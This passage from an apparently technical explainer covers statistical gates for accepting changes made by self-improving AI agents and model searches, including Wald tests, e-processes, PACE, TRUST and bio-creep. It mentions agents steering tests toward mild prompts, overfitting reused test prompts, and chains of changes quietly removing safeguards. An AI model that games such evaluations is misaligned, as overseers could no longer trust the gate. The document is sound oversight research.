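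With the false-pass rate of 0.00001 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 5,000 variants, and a false-fail rate of 5%, the pass boundary is 11.46 and the fail boundary is −3.00. A variant with no unsafe responses passes after 1,129 responses, and each unsafe response adds about 68 safe ones to that requirement. A variant can fail after about 50 responses if five of them are unsafe.

To find the average length of the test, divide the average final score by the average change per response. For an acceptable variant, the average change is

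0.99 × 0.01015 − 0.01 × 0.693 ≈ 0.00312.

An acceptable variant's score ends at 11.46 in 95% of tests and at −3.00 in the other 5%, for an average of about 10.74. The score rises by an average of 0.00312 per response, so the test takes about 3,440 responses on average. A degraded variant's score falls by an average of 0.00391 per response and almost always ends at −3.00, so its test takes about 765 responses on average.

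The fixed test needs 5,800 responses for either kind of variant. Across the search in the running example, Wald's test would use about 16.5 million responses instead of 29 million. The saving would be larger if more variants were degraded. If 4,500 of the 5,000 were degraded, the total would be about 5 million.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two failure rates. Their result applies to the test with exact boundaries, which are difficult to calculate. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that Wald's approximate boundaries, used above, don't guarantee both error rates. The true false-pass rate can be as high as α/(1 − β), which in this example is 0.0000105 instead of 0.00001.

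Using ln(1/α) and ln(β) as the boundaries guarantees both rates. In the example, this raises the upper boundary from 11.46 to 11.51, and an acceptable variant needs about 16 more responses on average, so there is little reason not to use them.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents that complete multi-step tasks, to detect drops in their success rate. In one example, an agent should succeed 90% of the time and the test has to detect a fall to 80%. The paper reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 seems to be a mistake, since the paper's own formulas give about 54 trials in both cases. When these formulas are used for a safety gate, α is the false-fail rate and β is the false-pass rate, because Bhardwaj's null hypothesis is that the agent is fine.

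### What the averages assume

The figures of 3,440 and 765 depend on several assumptions:

- **The true failure rate is exactly 1% or 2%.** A variant in between takes longer because the score drifts slowly. At a true rate of about 1.3%, the average is nearly 6,000 responses, slightly more than the fixed test. A variant with a rate of 0.5% needs only about 1,700.
- **The score stops exactly on a boundary.** Each unsafe response moves the score by 0.693, so a failing variant usually ends somewhat below −3.00. Allowing for this overshoot raises the average for degraded variants to about 830 responses and lowers the false-fail rate to about 4%.
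- **The responses are independent.** The score would count ten correlated responses to one prompt as ten separate pieces of evidence, so the developer should collect one response per prompt.
- **The judge makes no mistakes.** If the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and flags 1% of safe ones, and the developer adjusts the score for those error rates, the averages rise to about 6,500 and 1,600.
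- **The test has no maximum length.** Some tests run much longer than the average, so most developers will want a limit. If a variant reaches the limit without a decision, it should fail. Failing it keeps the false-pass rate within α, at the cost of rejecting more acceptable variants.

A judge error is more serious when the developer doesn't know about it. With the earlier judge that misses 40% of unsafe responses, a degraded variant's score rises on average, and the variant passes about 80% of the time in a test designed to pass it once in 100,000.

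### Betting against the claim that the variant is degraded

Wald's test is one of a family of tests that statisticians describe as betting games. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis that the variant is degraded. Before each response, the developer chooses how much to stake on it being safe. The odds are fair for a variant that fails on 2% of responses, so the developer cannot expect to profit if the variant fails at that rate. If the developer's wealth grows very large anyway, the null hypothesis is probably false.

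The scores in Wald's test correspond to one such bet. A safe response multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, and an unsafe one halves it. If the true failure rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.98 × 1.0102 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.

For a variant with a higher failure rate, the average is below 1 and the expected wealth shrinks. The running wealth is an e-process, meaning its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whatever stopping rule the developer uses.

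Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. It states that if the variant is degraded, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the developer stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100,000. A degraded variant's expected wealth can't be more than 1, so its chance of reaching 100,000 is at most 1 in 100,000. A chance of 1 in 50,000, for example, would alone contribute 100,000/50,000 = 2 to the expected wealth. The bound holds regardless of when or how often the developer checks, so they can check after every response, after every batch, or at irregular intervals.

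The developer can also stop because money has run out, record the wealth, and resume months later from the same figure. The bet may change during the test as long as it depends only on earlier responses. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of bet to choose a model's settings, with the null hypothesis that the risk at a given setting exceeds a limit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes for audits in which the auditor chooses what to test next based on earlier results. But in a gate based on an average failure rate, if an agent steers the test towards mild prompts, the odds are no longer fair and the guarantee fails.

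The guarantee also depends on carrying each variant's wealth over between submissions. If a variant fails and someone resubmits it with its wealth reset to 1, it gets another chance of up to α of a false pass, just as in the re-run case. Three resets would allow a total false-pass rate of about 4α. A gate can prevent this by checking whether the weights have been tested before and, if so, continuing from the recorded wealth.

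For a null of exactly 2% and an alternative of exactly 1%, the likelihood ratio is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest, as Ramdas and colleagues explain. An acceptable variant needs about 3,690 responses on average to reach a wealth of 100,000. Wald's test needs only 3,440 because its lower boundary ends some tests early. Failing every variant whose wealth falls to 0.05 restores that boundary.

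A bet tuned to one failure rate can perform badly at another. With the multipliers above, wealth tends to shrink for any variant with a true rate above about 1.44%, even though such a variant isn't degraded. Sokolova and Sokolov list a careless choice of bet among the method's main pitfalls and recommend simulating its power beforehand.

### PACE: a betting gate for agents that rewrite their own prompts

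ZayxShawn's PACE uses this method to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own prompt. It gives the current and the altered agent the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the altered agent is right and by 0.5 when only the current one is. If the change makes no difference, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. PACE keeps the change once the wealth reaches 1/α and rejects it if the problems run out first.

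At α = 5%, the wealth has to reach 20. Seven wins in a row bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. With one loss along the way, it takes ten wins. At α = 0.00001, the wealth has to reach 100,000, which takes 29 wins in a row.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The agent tested each edit on the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked the accepted edits on 120 other problems. The baseline was "greedy" acceptance, which keeps any edit that raises the measured score.

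In the first experiment, which used five random seeds, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. In the second, which used three seeds, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers were sampled at temperature 0.7.

| Experiment | Model size | Edits kept per run, greedy | Share of those that were false | Edits kept per run, PACE | Accuracy change, greedy (points) | Accuracy change, PACE (points) |
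|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 | +57 |
| Known improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An edit counted as false if accuracy on the 120 problems stayed the same or fell. In the first experiment, PACE kept only the real improvement in every run, and at 1.5 billion parameters it used about 18% fewer test problems than greedy acceptance. The difference in accuracy at 3 billion parameters is less certain, because the greedy results varied by 30 points between seeds.

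The results are good evidence that greedy acceptance keeps a lot of noise, but weaker evidence about PACE's error rate, because five kept edits per model with no false ones are compatible with a true share of false edits as high as 45%. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems also kept only the real improvement, so the first experiment doesn't show that betting is more accurate. When ZayxShawn made the improvement smaller, about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18, although 17% of the edits it kept were false.

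PACE tests for gains in task performance, and none of these experiments measured safety. Its guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to the whole run. If a safety gate gave the same guarantee at 5%, a search with 250 degraded variants could expect up to 12 or 13 false passes. Lowering α to 0.00001 would fix this, but only with a much larger test. On 40 problems, even an improvement of 57 points gives a net gain of about 23 wins, which is too few to reach the threshold of 1/α, or 100,000.

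*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that counts each self-modification against a fixed error budget. It raised the number of software problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and Sengupta left the gate for changes to the agent's prompts and tools out of the live software tests because it took too long to run. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how well that gate works.

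### Changing the bet for a safety gate

PACE's null hypothesis, that the candidate is no better, is too strict for most safety gates. They need a bet against the claim that the variant is worse by at least the margin. Sokolova and Sokolov give a bet of this form for abandoning drug trials that have little hope of success. Let V be 1 if the variant fails on a prompt and 0 otherwise, and let I be the same for the incumbent. With a margin Δ and a stake λ, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

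1 + λ(Δ − V + I).

If the variant's failure rate exceeds the incumbent's by Δ or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies. With a margin of one percentage point and λ = 0.5, the multipliers are:

| Result on a prompt | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both models fail, or neither does | 1.005 |
| Only the variant fails | 0.505 |
| Only the incumbent fails | 1.505 |

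This bet counts agreement between the two models as evidence in the variant's favour, because a degraded variant would disagree with the incumbent more often. PACE ignores prompts on which the models agree. If both models fail on 1% of prompts and share half of those failures, the variant needs about 3,200 prompts on average to reach a wealth of 100,000. The developer doesn't need to know the incumbent's failure rate to use this bet.

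### Fixed, group-sequential and anytime-valid tests

In a group-sequential test, the developer fixes a few looks in advance and sets thresholds strict enough to keep the total false-pass rate within α. In the earlier example with looks at 1,000 and 2,000 responses, lowering the thresholds from 12 and 29 to 11 and 28 reduces the false-pass rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. The developer can also fail any variant with 18 or more failures at the first look. About 96% of acceptable variants still pass.

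The table compares the methods for a single variant, with both error rates at about 5% except that the e-process has no lower boundary.

| Test | When the developer can decide | Average responses, acceptable variant | Average responses, degraded variant | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Once, at the end | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| Group-sequential | At 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,290 | 1,270 | 2,000 |
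| Wald's test | After any response | 850 | 680 | No limit |
| E-process | At any time | 960 | Until the developer gives up | No limit |

The anytime-valid tests have low average sample sizes partly because they can continue for as long as necessary. Limiting their length reduces their power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference (for a safety gate, of passing an acceptable variant). In Sokolova and Sokolov's trials, where the drug raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, a group-sequential test detected the benefit 86.1% of the time and an e-process 72.3%, with the same maximum number of patients and almost the same average. Part of the reason is that the e-process had a false-positive rate of only 1.2%, although 2.5% was allowed. The ranking reversed when the simulated analyst checked continuously.

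In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test with 2,676 observations had 95% power, while an anytime-valid test checked only at that sample size had 73%. A fixed test is therefore the better choice for a developer who plans to check the results only once. In the simulations in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), anytime-valid tests needed a larger maximum sample than fixed tests to reach the same power, but their average sample was no larger and sometimes smaller.

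*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that flexible trial designs and e-processes are mathematically equivalent but usually serve different aims, which a single test can't fully achieve together. Trial designers try to use the whole permitted error rate, which gives more power, while users of e-processes often leave some of it unused so that they can continue an unfinished test later.

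Recent methods reduce the loss of power by starting from a fixed-sample test. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) tracks the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the fixed-sample test will eventually reject. The resulting sequential test agrees with the fixed-sample test at the final sample size. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) stop as soon as that probability is high enough, and report near-optimal power.

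In the running example, suppose the fixed test has 1,000 responses and a threshold of 12 failures, and a variant has five failures after 800 responses. Even a degraded variant would have about a 95% chance of adding seven or fewer failures in the last 200 and staying within the threshold, so the developer could pass the variant now. If the developer passes variants whenever this chance reaches 90%, Ville's inequality limits the false-pass rate to 3.8%/0.9, or about 4.2%.

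Fixed tests are the easiest to run, since the developer can generate all the responses at once and count the failures. Group-sequential tests require everyone to follow a schedule, and the developer has to recalculate the thresholds if it changes. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group-sequential tests when looks at the data are planned, and e-processes when looks are frequent or unpredictable. An automated search usually has frequent or unpredictable looks, because agents can check scores at any time and computing capacity varies. It also runs thousands of tests, so a low average test length matters more than the maximum. Checking after every batch of 100 responses instead of after each one uses fewer than 100 extra responses per variant and preserves the guarantee on the false-pass rate.

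## Accepting a long chain of changes

The previous sections compared a batch of variants with one incumbent, but an automated search often runs as a chain. An agent changes the incumbent, and if the new variant passes the gate, it becomes the next incumbent. Small losses can then accumulate along the chain. The developer also can't divide the error budget by the number of tests, because nobody knows how many variants the agent will propose.

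### How small losses add up

Suppose the developer uses a tolerance band of 0.5 points above the current incumbent's failure rate. A variant that fails on 1.5% of responses can replace an incumbent that fails on 1%, and a variant that fails on 2% can then replace that one. After ten such acceptances, the model fails on 6% of responses, five points more than at the start. If a false pass means accepting a variant more than one point worse than the current incumbent, none of the ten counts as one. A variant that is half a point worse passes slightly more than half the time, so about 20 such proposals would be enough to produce ten acceptances.

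Smaller increases in the failure rate are even harder to catch. With 1,000 responses and a threshold of 15 failures, a variant with a true failure rate of 1.1% passes about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for one that matches the incumbent's 1%. Ten such increases of 0.1 percentage points would double the failure rate to 2%. Distinguishing 1.1% from 1% with both error rates at 5% would take about 112,000 responses per variant, so longer tests aren't a practical solution.

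A chain of accepted changes is likely to drift towards less safety when the proposed changes tend to reduce safety, for example because the agent is looking for capability. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made models more harmful, which suggests that this case is realistic. If changes are as likely to help as to harm, the gate removes the worst ones and the chain tends to get safer.

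### Bio-creep in medical software

If each new drug is allowed to be worse than the previous one by up to some margin, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a protocol for updates in advance and then release them without a new review each time, but it didn't specify how to determine which updates the protocol should allow.

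They simulated a classifier with two scores: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on each score and better on at least one. They compared several policies over 50 simulated runs per scenario:

- "Blind" approves every update.
- "Fixed" keeps the first version forever.
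- "Baseline" tests each update against the first version, at a 5% level.
- "Reset" tests each update against the latest approved version, also at 5%.
- "BAC" requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
- "BABR" makes the same comparisons but earns extra error budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

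In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 time steps, then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. The table shows the sensitivity of the final version. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
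|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first scenario, Reset approved nearly nine updates on average and lost about seven points on both scores. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved by ten points, the first version was such a weak standard that Baseline approved updates that lost much of that gain. Only the policies that compared each update with every approved version did well in both scenarios.

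The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. In a scenario where every proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4%, but their table lists the same final sensitivity for both, so the loss came from delayed approvals.

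A lifetime guarantee would make the delay longer. A policy with an unlimited window uses up its error budget without recovering any, so it gradually loses the power to approve anything, a problem known as alpha-death. BAC avoids this by restoring the budget after 15 steps. Its guarantee therefore covers each window rather than the whole run, and would allow two or three bad approvals over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy of this kind can protect indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

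Their guarantees also assume that conditions stay the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC averaged 68.7% sensitivity, worse than the 71.2% from never updating. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposed a policy for changing conditions. The policy can decline to make a prediction and take a fixed penalty instead, and its average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin if conditions change gradually. For a language model, declining might mean handing the request to a person or an older model.

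### A frozen reference

For a single failure rate, comparing a variant with every accepted version is the same as comparing it with the safest one. The developer can therefore keep one frozen reference model and measure the margin from it instead of from the current model. If the reference fails 1% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the limit stays at 2% however many variants are accepted.

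The reference should change only when a separate test shows that a later version is safer. If that test shows that a version fails on 0.4% of responses, that version becomes the new reference and the limit falls to 1.4%. If the reference never changed, later versions could lose much of the safety gained earlier in the chain, as happened under Baseline.

A chain that has drifted towards the limit is hard to continue. If the incumbent fails on 1.5% of responses, a new variant with the same rate passes the 5,800-response test from the batch example only about 6% of the time. Most further progress would have to come from variants with a lower failure rate than the incumbent.

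A frozen reference also helps expose false passes. If a degraded variant becomes the incumbent, variants built on it will usually carry the same fault, and nearly all of them will fail against the same limit. The developer should treat a long run of failures after an acceptance as a warning, retest the incumbent on a larger sample, and return to the previous version if the incumbent is degraded. If the limit moved with the incumbent, the later variants would pass and the fault would stay hidden.

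The developer has to keep the reference model's weights as well as its score. If the prompts or the judge change, the old score is no longer comparable with new variants' scores, and the developer has to rerun the reference on the new test.

### Dividing an error budget without knowing the total

The Bonferroni correction gives each of *N* tests an equal part of the error budget, which is impossible when *N* is unknown. A spending schedule gives each test a smaller part than the one before, so that the total never exceeds the budget however long the chain becomes. If δ is the budget for the whole chain, one such schedule gives test number *k* a false-pass rate of

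α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

The proof takes two lines:

P(at least one false pass) ≤ Σ P(false pass on test k) ≤ Σ δ/[k(k + 1)]

= δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ.

The first line is the bound behind the Bonferroni correction. In the second line, each term cancels part of the next, and only the 1 remains.

The tests needn't be independent, but each false-pass rate has to hold whatever happened earlier in the chain. The developer must therefore choose the variant and its α_k before drawing the test data. Every test counts towards *k*, including failed and interrupted ones. Restarting at *k* = 1 after each acceptance would grant a new risk budget each time, so ten restarts at 5% each could bring the total risk close to 50%.

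The table shows the schedule for a budget of 5%. The earlier formula gives the number of responses, using an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 2% and a false-fail rate of 5%.

| Test number | False-pass rate allowed | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,920 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2,490 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,940 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 6,120 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 8,270 |
| 5,000 | 0.0000002% | 9,750 |

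The first 5,000 tests would need about 44 million responses in total, compared with 29 million under Bonferroni. That is about half as many again, because the developer doesn't know how long the chain will be. If the developer kept every test at 5,800 responses, the chain would slow down, because the 5,000th test would pass only about half of the acceptable variants and later tests would pass even fewer.

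A spending schedule limits false passes, but it doesn't prevent drift, because a decline within the margin isn't a false pass. If the developer measures the margin from the latest incumbent, these declines can add up to five points even when the chain stays within its 5% false-pass budget. The developer also has to compare variants with a frozen reference, or use the null hypothesis that each new variant is no better than the incumbent.

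### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues take the second route in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025, since revised). A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for a trained model, so Wu and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. With an error budget of 5% for the whole run, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement, which would rule out drift on the tested measure. All their experiments measure task performance, not safety.

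In the main experiment, the system adjusted a program for numerical integration, trying to solve as many of 36 problems as possible. Because the researchers could calculate the true success rate of every setting, they knew which acceptances were errors. They ran 2,000 chains of 40 proposals each. The results at the looser of two accuracy requirements were:

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
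|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick screen of eight problems | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at a 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Confirmation clearly prevented errors, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick screen under the run-wide schedule, for a gain of less than two points. The schedule was no improvement over an ordinary 5% test. At the stricter accuracy requirement, the quick screen also made no errors, and the schedule needed three times as many evaluations to reach the same result.

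In a second set of simulations, where proposals had known good, bad or zero effects, the schedule did reduce false acceptances. At least one occurred in 0.15% to 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under a 5% test for each proposal. But the schedule also rejected more improvements, and its final result was worse in all four settings. At least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only false acceptances were changes with no effect. Under either rule, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

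Improvements were lost partly because of the schedule and partly because the confirmation test had little power to detect small gains. For one of the smaller gains, the test had a 29% chance of detecting it at a 5% level and only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have raised the 4.6% to 14.6%. A better test would therefore have helped, but only more data could have made the gate reliable at that level.

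Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier, with only two proposals. The first lowered the learning rate and raised accuracy by 11.9 points over 25,000 paired tests, so the system accepted it. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, compared with four hours for training and development tests, so strict testing can add little computation when answers are short and training is slow. They stress that one run with two decisions can't show how often the method errs, and that an ordinary 5% test would have made the same decisions.

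Their guarantee concerns average performance and doesn't limit rare disasters. They also prove that a chain with a fixed lifetime budget will accept only finitely many changes if each test can provide only a bounded amount of evidence. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the chain would stop accepting changes.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad acceptances

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue that limiting the chance of even one false acceptance makes a gate too conservative. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, which is the false-pass share applied to a chain. A change is bad if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε.

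TRUST starts with a budget *q* and spends part of it in each round. If it has already accepted *R* changes and spends an amount *c* on the next test, that test may have a false-pass rate of

α = c × (R + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. In the experiments, *q* was 30% over 30 rounds, which by default means spending one percentage point per round. The first test then has a false-pass rate of 1%, and after four acceptances the rate rises to 5%. Under the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] with a 5% budget, the 30th test has a rate of about 0.005% however many changes have passed.

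The more lenient tests still keep the expected share of bad changes among those accepted at or below *q*. If TRUST accepts a bad change after *R* earlier acceptances, the run will end with at least *R* + 1 acceptances, so this error adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the final share. TRUST accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so testing one adds at most α/(*R* + 1) to the expected share. This equals the amount *c* that TRUST took from the budget for that test, and these amounts total at most *q*.

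A language model adjusts the budget to give promising candidates a larger share. It makes this adjustment before the test, so a poor judgement wastes budget but doesn't break the guarantee. In one ablation, the final score was 44.9% with this step and 43.8% without it, a difference within the experiment's noise.

TRUST tests every candidate on the same pool of questions, so a candidate may do well because the agent has learned from earlier results on those questions. To correct for this, TRUST requires more evidence when a question has probably been used before. In the experiments, the margin was ten points, and the correction reduced it to eight once every question had been used. But Gao and colleagues had to choose the strength of the correction themselves, and the guarantee fails if reuse inflates scores by more than they assumed.

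Gao and colleagues tested two language models on question answering, reading comprehension and programming, for six settings in total. Agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, with five runs per setting. The table averages the results over the six settings. The third column counts any change that didn't improve the score, even if it was within the margin.

| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted changes that didn't help | Improvements accepted | Largest drop during a run (points) |
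|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

Given the reported standard errors, TRUST's lead over greedy acceptance could be due to chance, but TRUST accepted far fewer bad changes. Its lead over PACE, the betting gate that controls the error for each candidate separately, is more convincing. A second version of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which used a different test, never accepted any changes.

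Run-wide control only partly explains why the Statistical Gödel Machine did so badly. The Hoeffding test is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, which makes it very conservative. With 200 questions, it requires a measured gain of 17 points to accept a change at the ordinary 5% level, without any correction for the length of the run, and 19 points at the 2.5% level of the first test in the schedule. TRUST also had an easier task in the comparison, because it may accept a change that makes the score slightly worse.

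To serve as a safety gate, TRUST would need a narrower margin, because ten points is far too wide for failures that occur in 1% of responses. It would also need to measure that margin from something other than the latest incumbent. Otherwise, ten accepted changes could each lose nine points without any of them counting as bad. The drops in the experiments were tiny, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a large cumulative decline.

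### Whether the whole run needs an error limit

One argument against run-wide control is that it rejects useful changes to prevent errors that often do no damage. Wu and colleagues' experiments support this criticism of their own method, since an ordinary 5% test for each change gave equal or better results with fewer resources.

But those chains had only 40 proposals. In the simulations, up to 3.95% of runs under the per-change test had a false acceptance. If errors continued at that rate, a chain of 5,000 proposals would have about a 99% chance of at least one false acceptance, while the schedule would keep the chance below 5%. The per-change test would have about a 6% chance of accepting a harmful change over 5,000 proposals, but this estimate is based on only one run in 2,000 that accepted a harmful change.

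Most of the changes falsely accepted in those simulations had no effect, so accepting them wasted effort at worst. A gate that tests only whether a variant is no worse than the reference would correctly pass such changes. Its false passes are variants that exceed the limit for unsafe answers, so preventing them matters more.

Limiting the share of bad acceptances also gives weaker protection in a chain than in a batch, where the developer often deploys only one of the variants that pass. In a chain, the final model contains every accepted change. If 5% of 100 accepted changes were bad, it would contain five bad changes on average. If each raised the failure rate by one percentage point and nothing offset them, the final model's failure rate would be five points higher.

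Run-wide control is therefore justified when the developer deploys each accepted variant, or when a single degraded one could do serious harm. If an acceptance only sets the starting point for the next experiment, a lenient gate with a frozen reference is usually enough, provided the developer tests the final model separately on new prompts before anyone uses it. Testing at intervals, for example after every 20 acceptances, limits how much work the developer loses if the model fails.

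### Scrivens's limit on long chains

Scrivens claims that a statistical gate can't allow steady improvement over a long chain and also keep the total risk bounded. His earlier formula gives the highest pass rate for safe changes at a given false-pass rate. For a chain of *N* steps with a total budget *B*, the best strategy is to divide the budget equally, so the expected number of safe changes that the gate accepts is at most

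N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

assuming that every step offers a safe change. Here Δ is again the separation between the scores of safe and unsafe changes, in standard deviations.

With a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each test can have a false-pass rate of at most one in a million. The gate would then accept a safe change with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) + 1) ≈ Φ(−4.75 + 1) = Φ(−3.75) ≈ 0.000087, or only about 87 of every million safe changes.

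The calculation is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the separation:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |
| 6 | 894,000 |

At a separation of 6, the same formula gives an acceptance rate of about 89% for safe changes. The separation grows with the square root of the number of responses sampled, so a developer can increase it by collecting more. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate at that separation takes about 6,200 responses per variant. For a chain of a billion steps with the same budget and pass rate, it would take about 9,300. Scrivens's theorem shows that a gate with a fixed amount of evidence per change will eventually block nearly everything, but it doesn't apply if the gate collects more evidence per change as the chain gets longer.

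He lists several exceptions to his results, including short chains and cases where safe and unsafe changes don't overlap, but he doesn't list a gate that collects more evidence over time. His extension to changing conditions requires the difference between safe and unsafe changes to stay bounded, which excludes such a gate.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports low separations, between 0.06 and 0.09, for a different kind of gate. These gates tried to predict from a robot controller's parameters whether it would behave safely, without running it. All 18 classifiers in the main experiment failed the paper's criteria. Three other gates used the full behavioural test, and two of them accepted no unsafe controllers. Running the test took far more work than reading the parameters, but it provided the separation that the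 classifiers lacked.

Collecting more responses can't increase the separation indefinitely. If the judge's bias varies between variants with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a gap of one point can't give a separation above 4. A fixed set of prompts also limits the separation. With 1,000 prompts and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed 2,000, so the separation stays below about 3.7. At a false-pass rate of one in a million, a gate with that separation would accept only about 15% of safe changes.

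Scrivens's alternative is a gate that proves a change safe by showing that it stays close enough to a model already known to be safe. In a chain of changes, the system has to establish a new safe starting point whenever it reaches the edge of the proven region. On a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, it did this 42 times in 200 training steps and detected no violations, but a stricter set of 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that the simpler safety check had missed. For a language model, each new starting point still depends on a behavioural test, which has the same sampling noise and blind spots.

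### Losing redundant safeguards

A frozen reference and a spending schedule guard only against declines that the test measures. Many AI systems have several safeguards against the same harm, and a chain of changes can remove one of them while the others keep the score within the limit.

Suppose a harmful request has to get past an input filter, the model's own refusal and an output filter. Each misses 10% of harmful requests, independently of the others, so the system fails on 0.1% of them. A variant that never refuses anything raises the failure rate to 1%. With a limit of 2% and a threshold of 12 failures in 1,000 responses, this variant passes 79% of the time. Passing it is correct, because 1% is below the limit, but the system now depends on the two filters alone. If an attacker finds a way around one of them, the failure rate rises to 10%, compared with 1% before the change.

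Such losses are especially likely if refusals lower the capability score that the agent is trying to raise. When a change in the chain removes a safeguard, the gate rejects it only if the remaining safeguards can't keep the measured rate below the limit. The developer can test for this by switching off the filters and scoring the model alone, with a separate limit for its failure rate. Safeguards inside the model are harder to switch off, so testing them may require prompts known to defeat one safeguard and reach the next.

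## Choosing among the variants that pass and reusing the test prompts

Thousands of variants may pass a gate, but the developer usually deploys only one. The variant with the lowest failure count is almost certainly less safe than that count suggests, and the most capable variant may be more likely to be degraded than the others that passed. If the agents proposing variants see earlier scores, later variants can also fit the test prompts without being any safer in general.

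### The winner's curse

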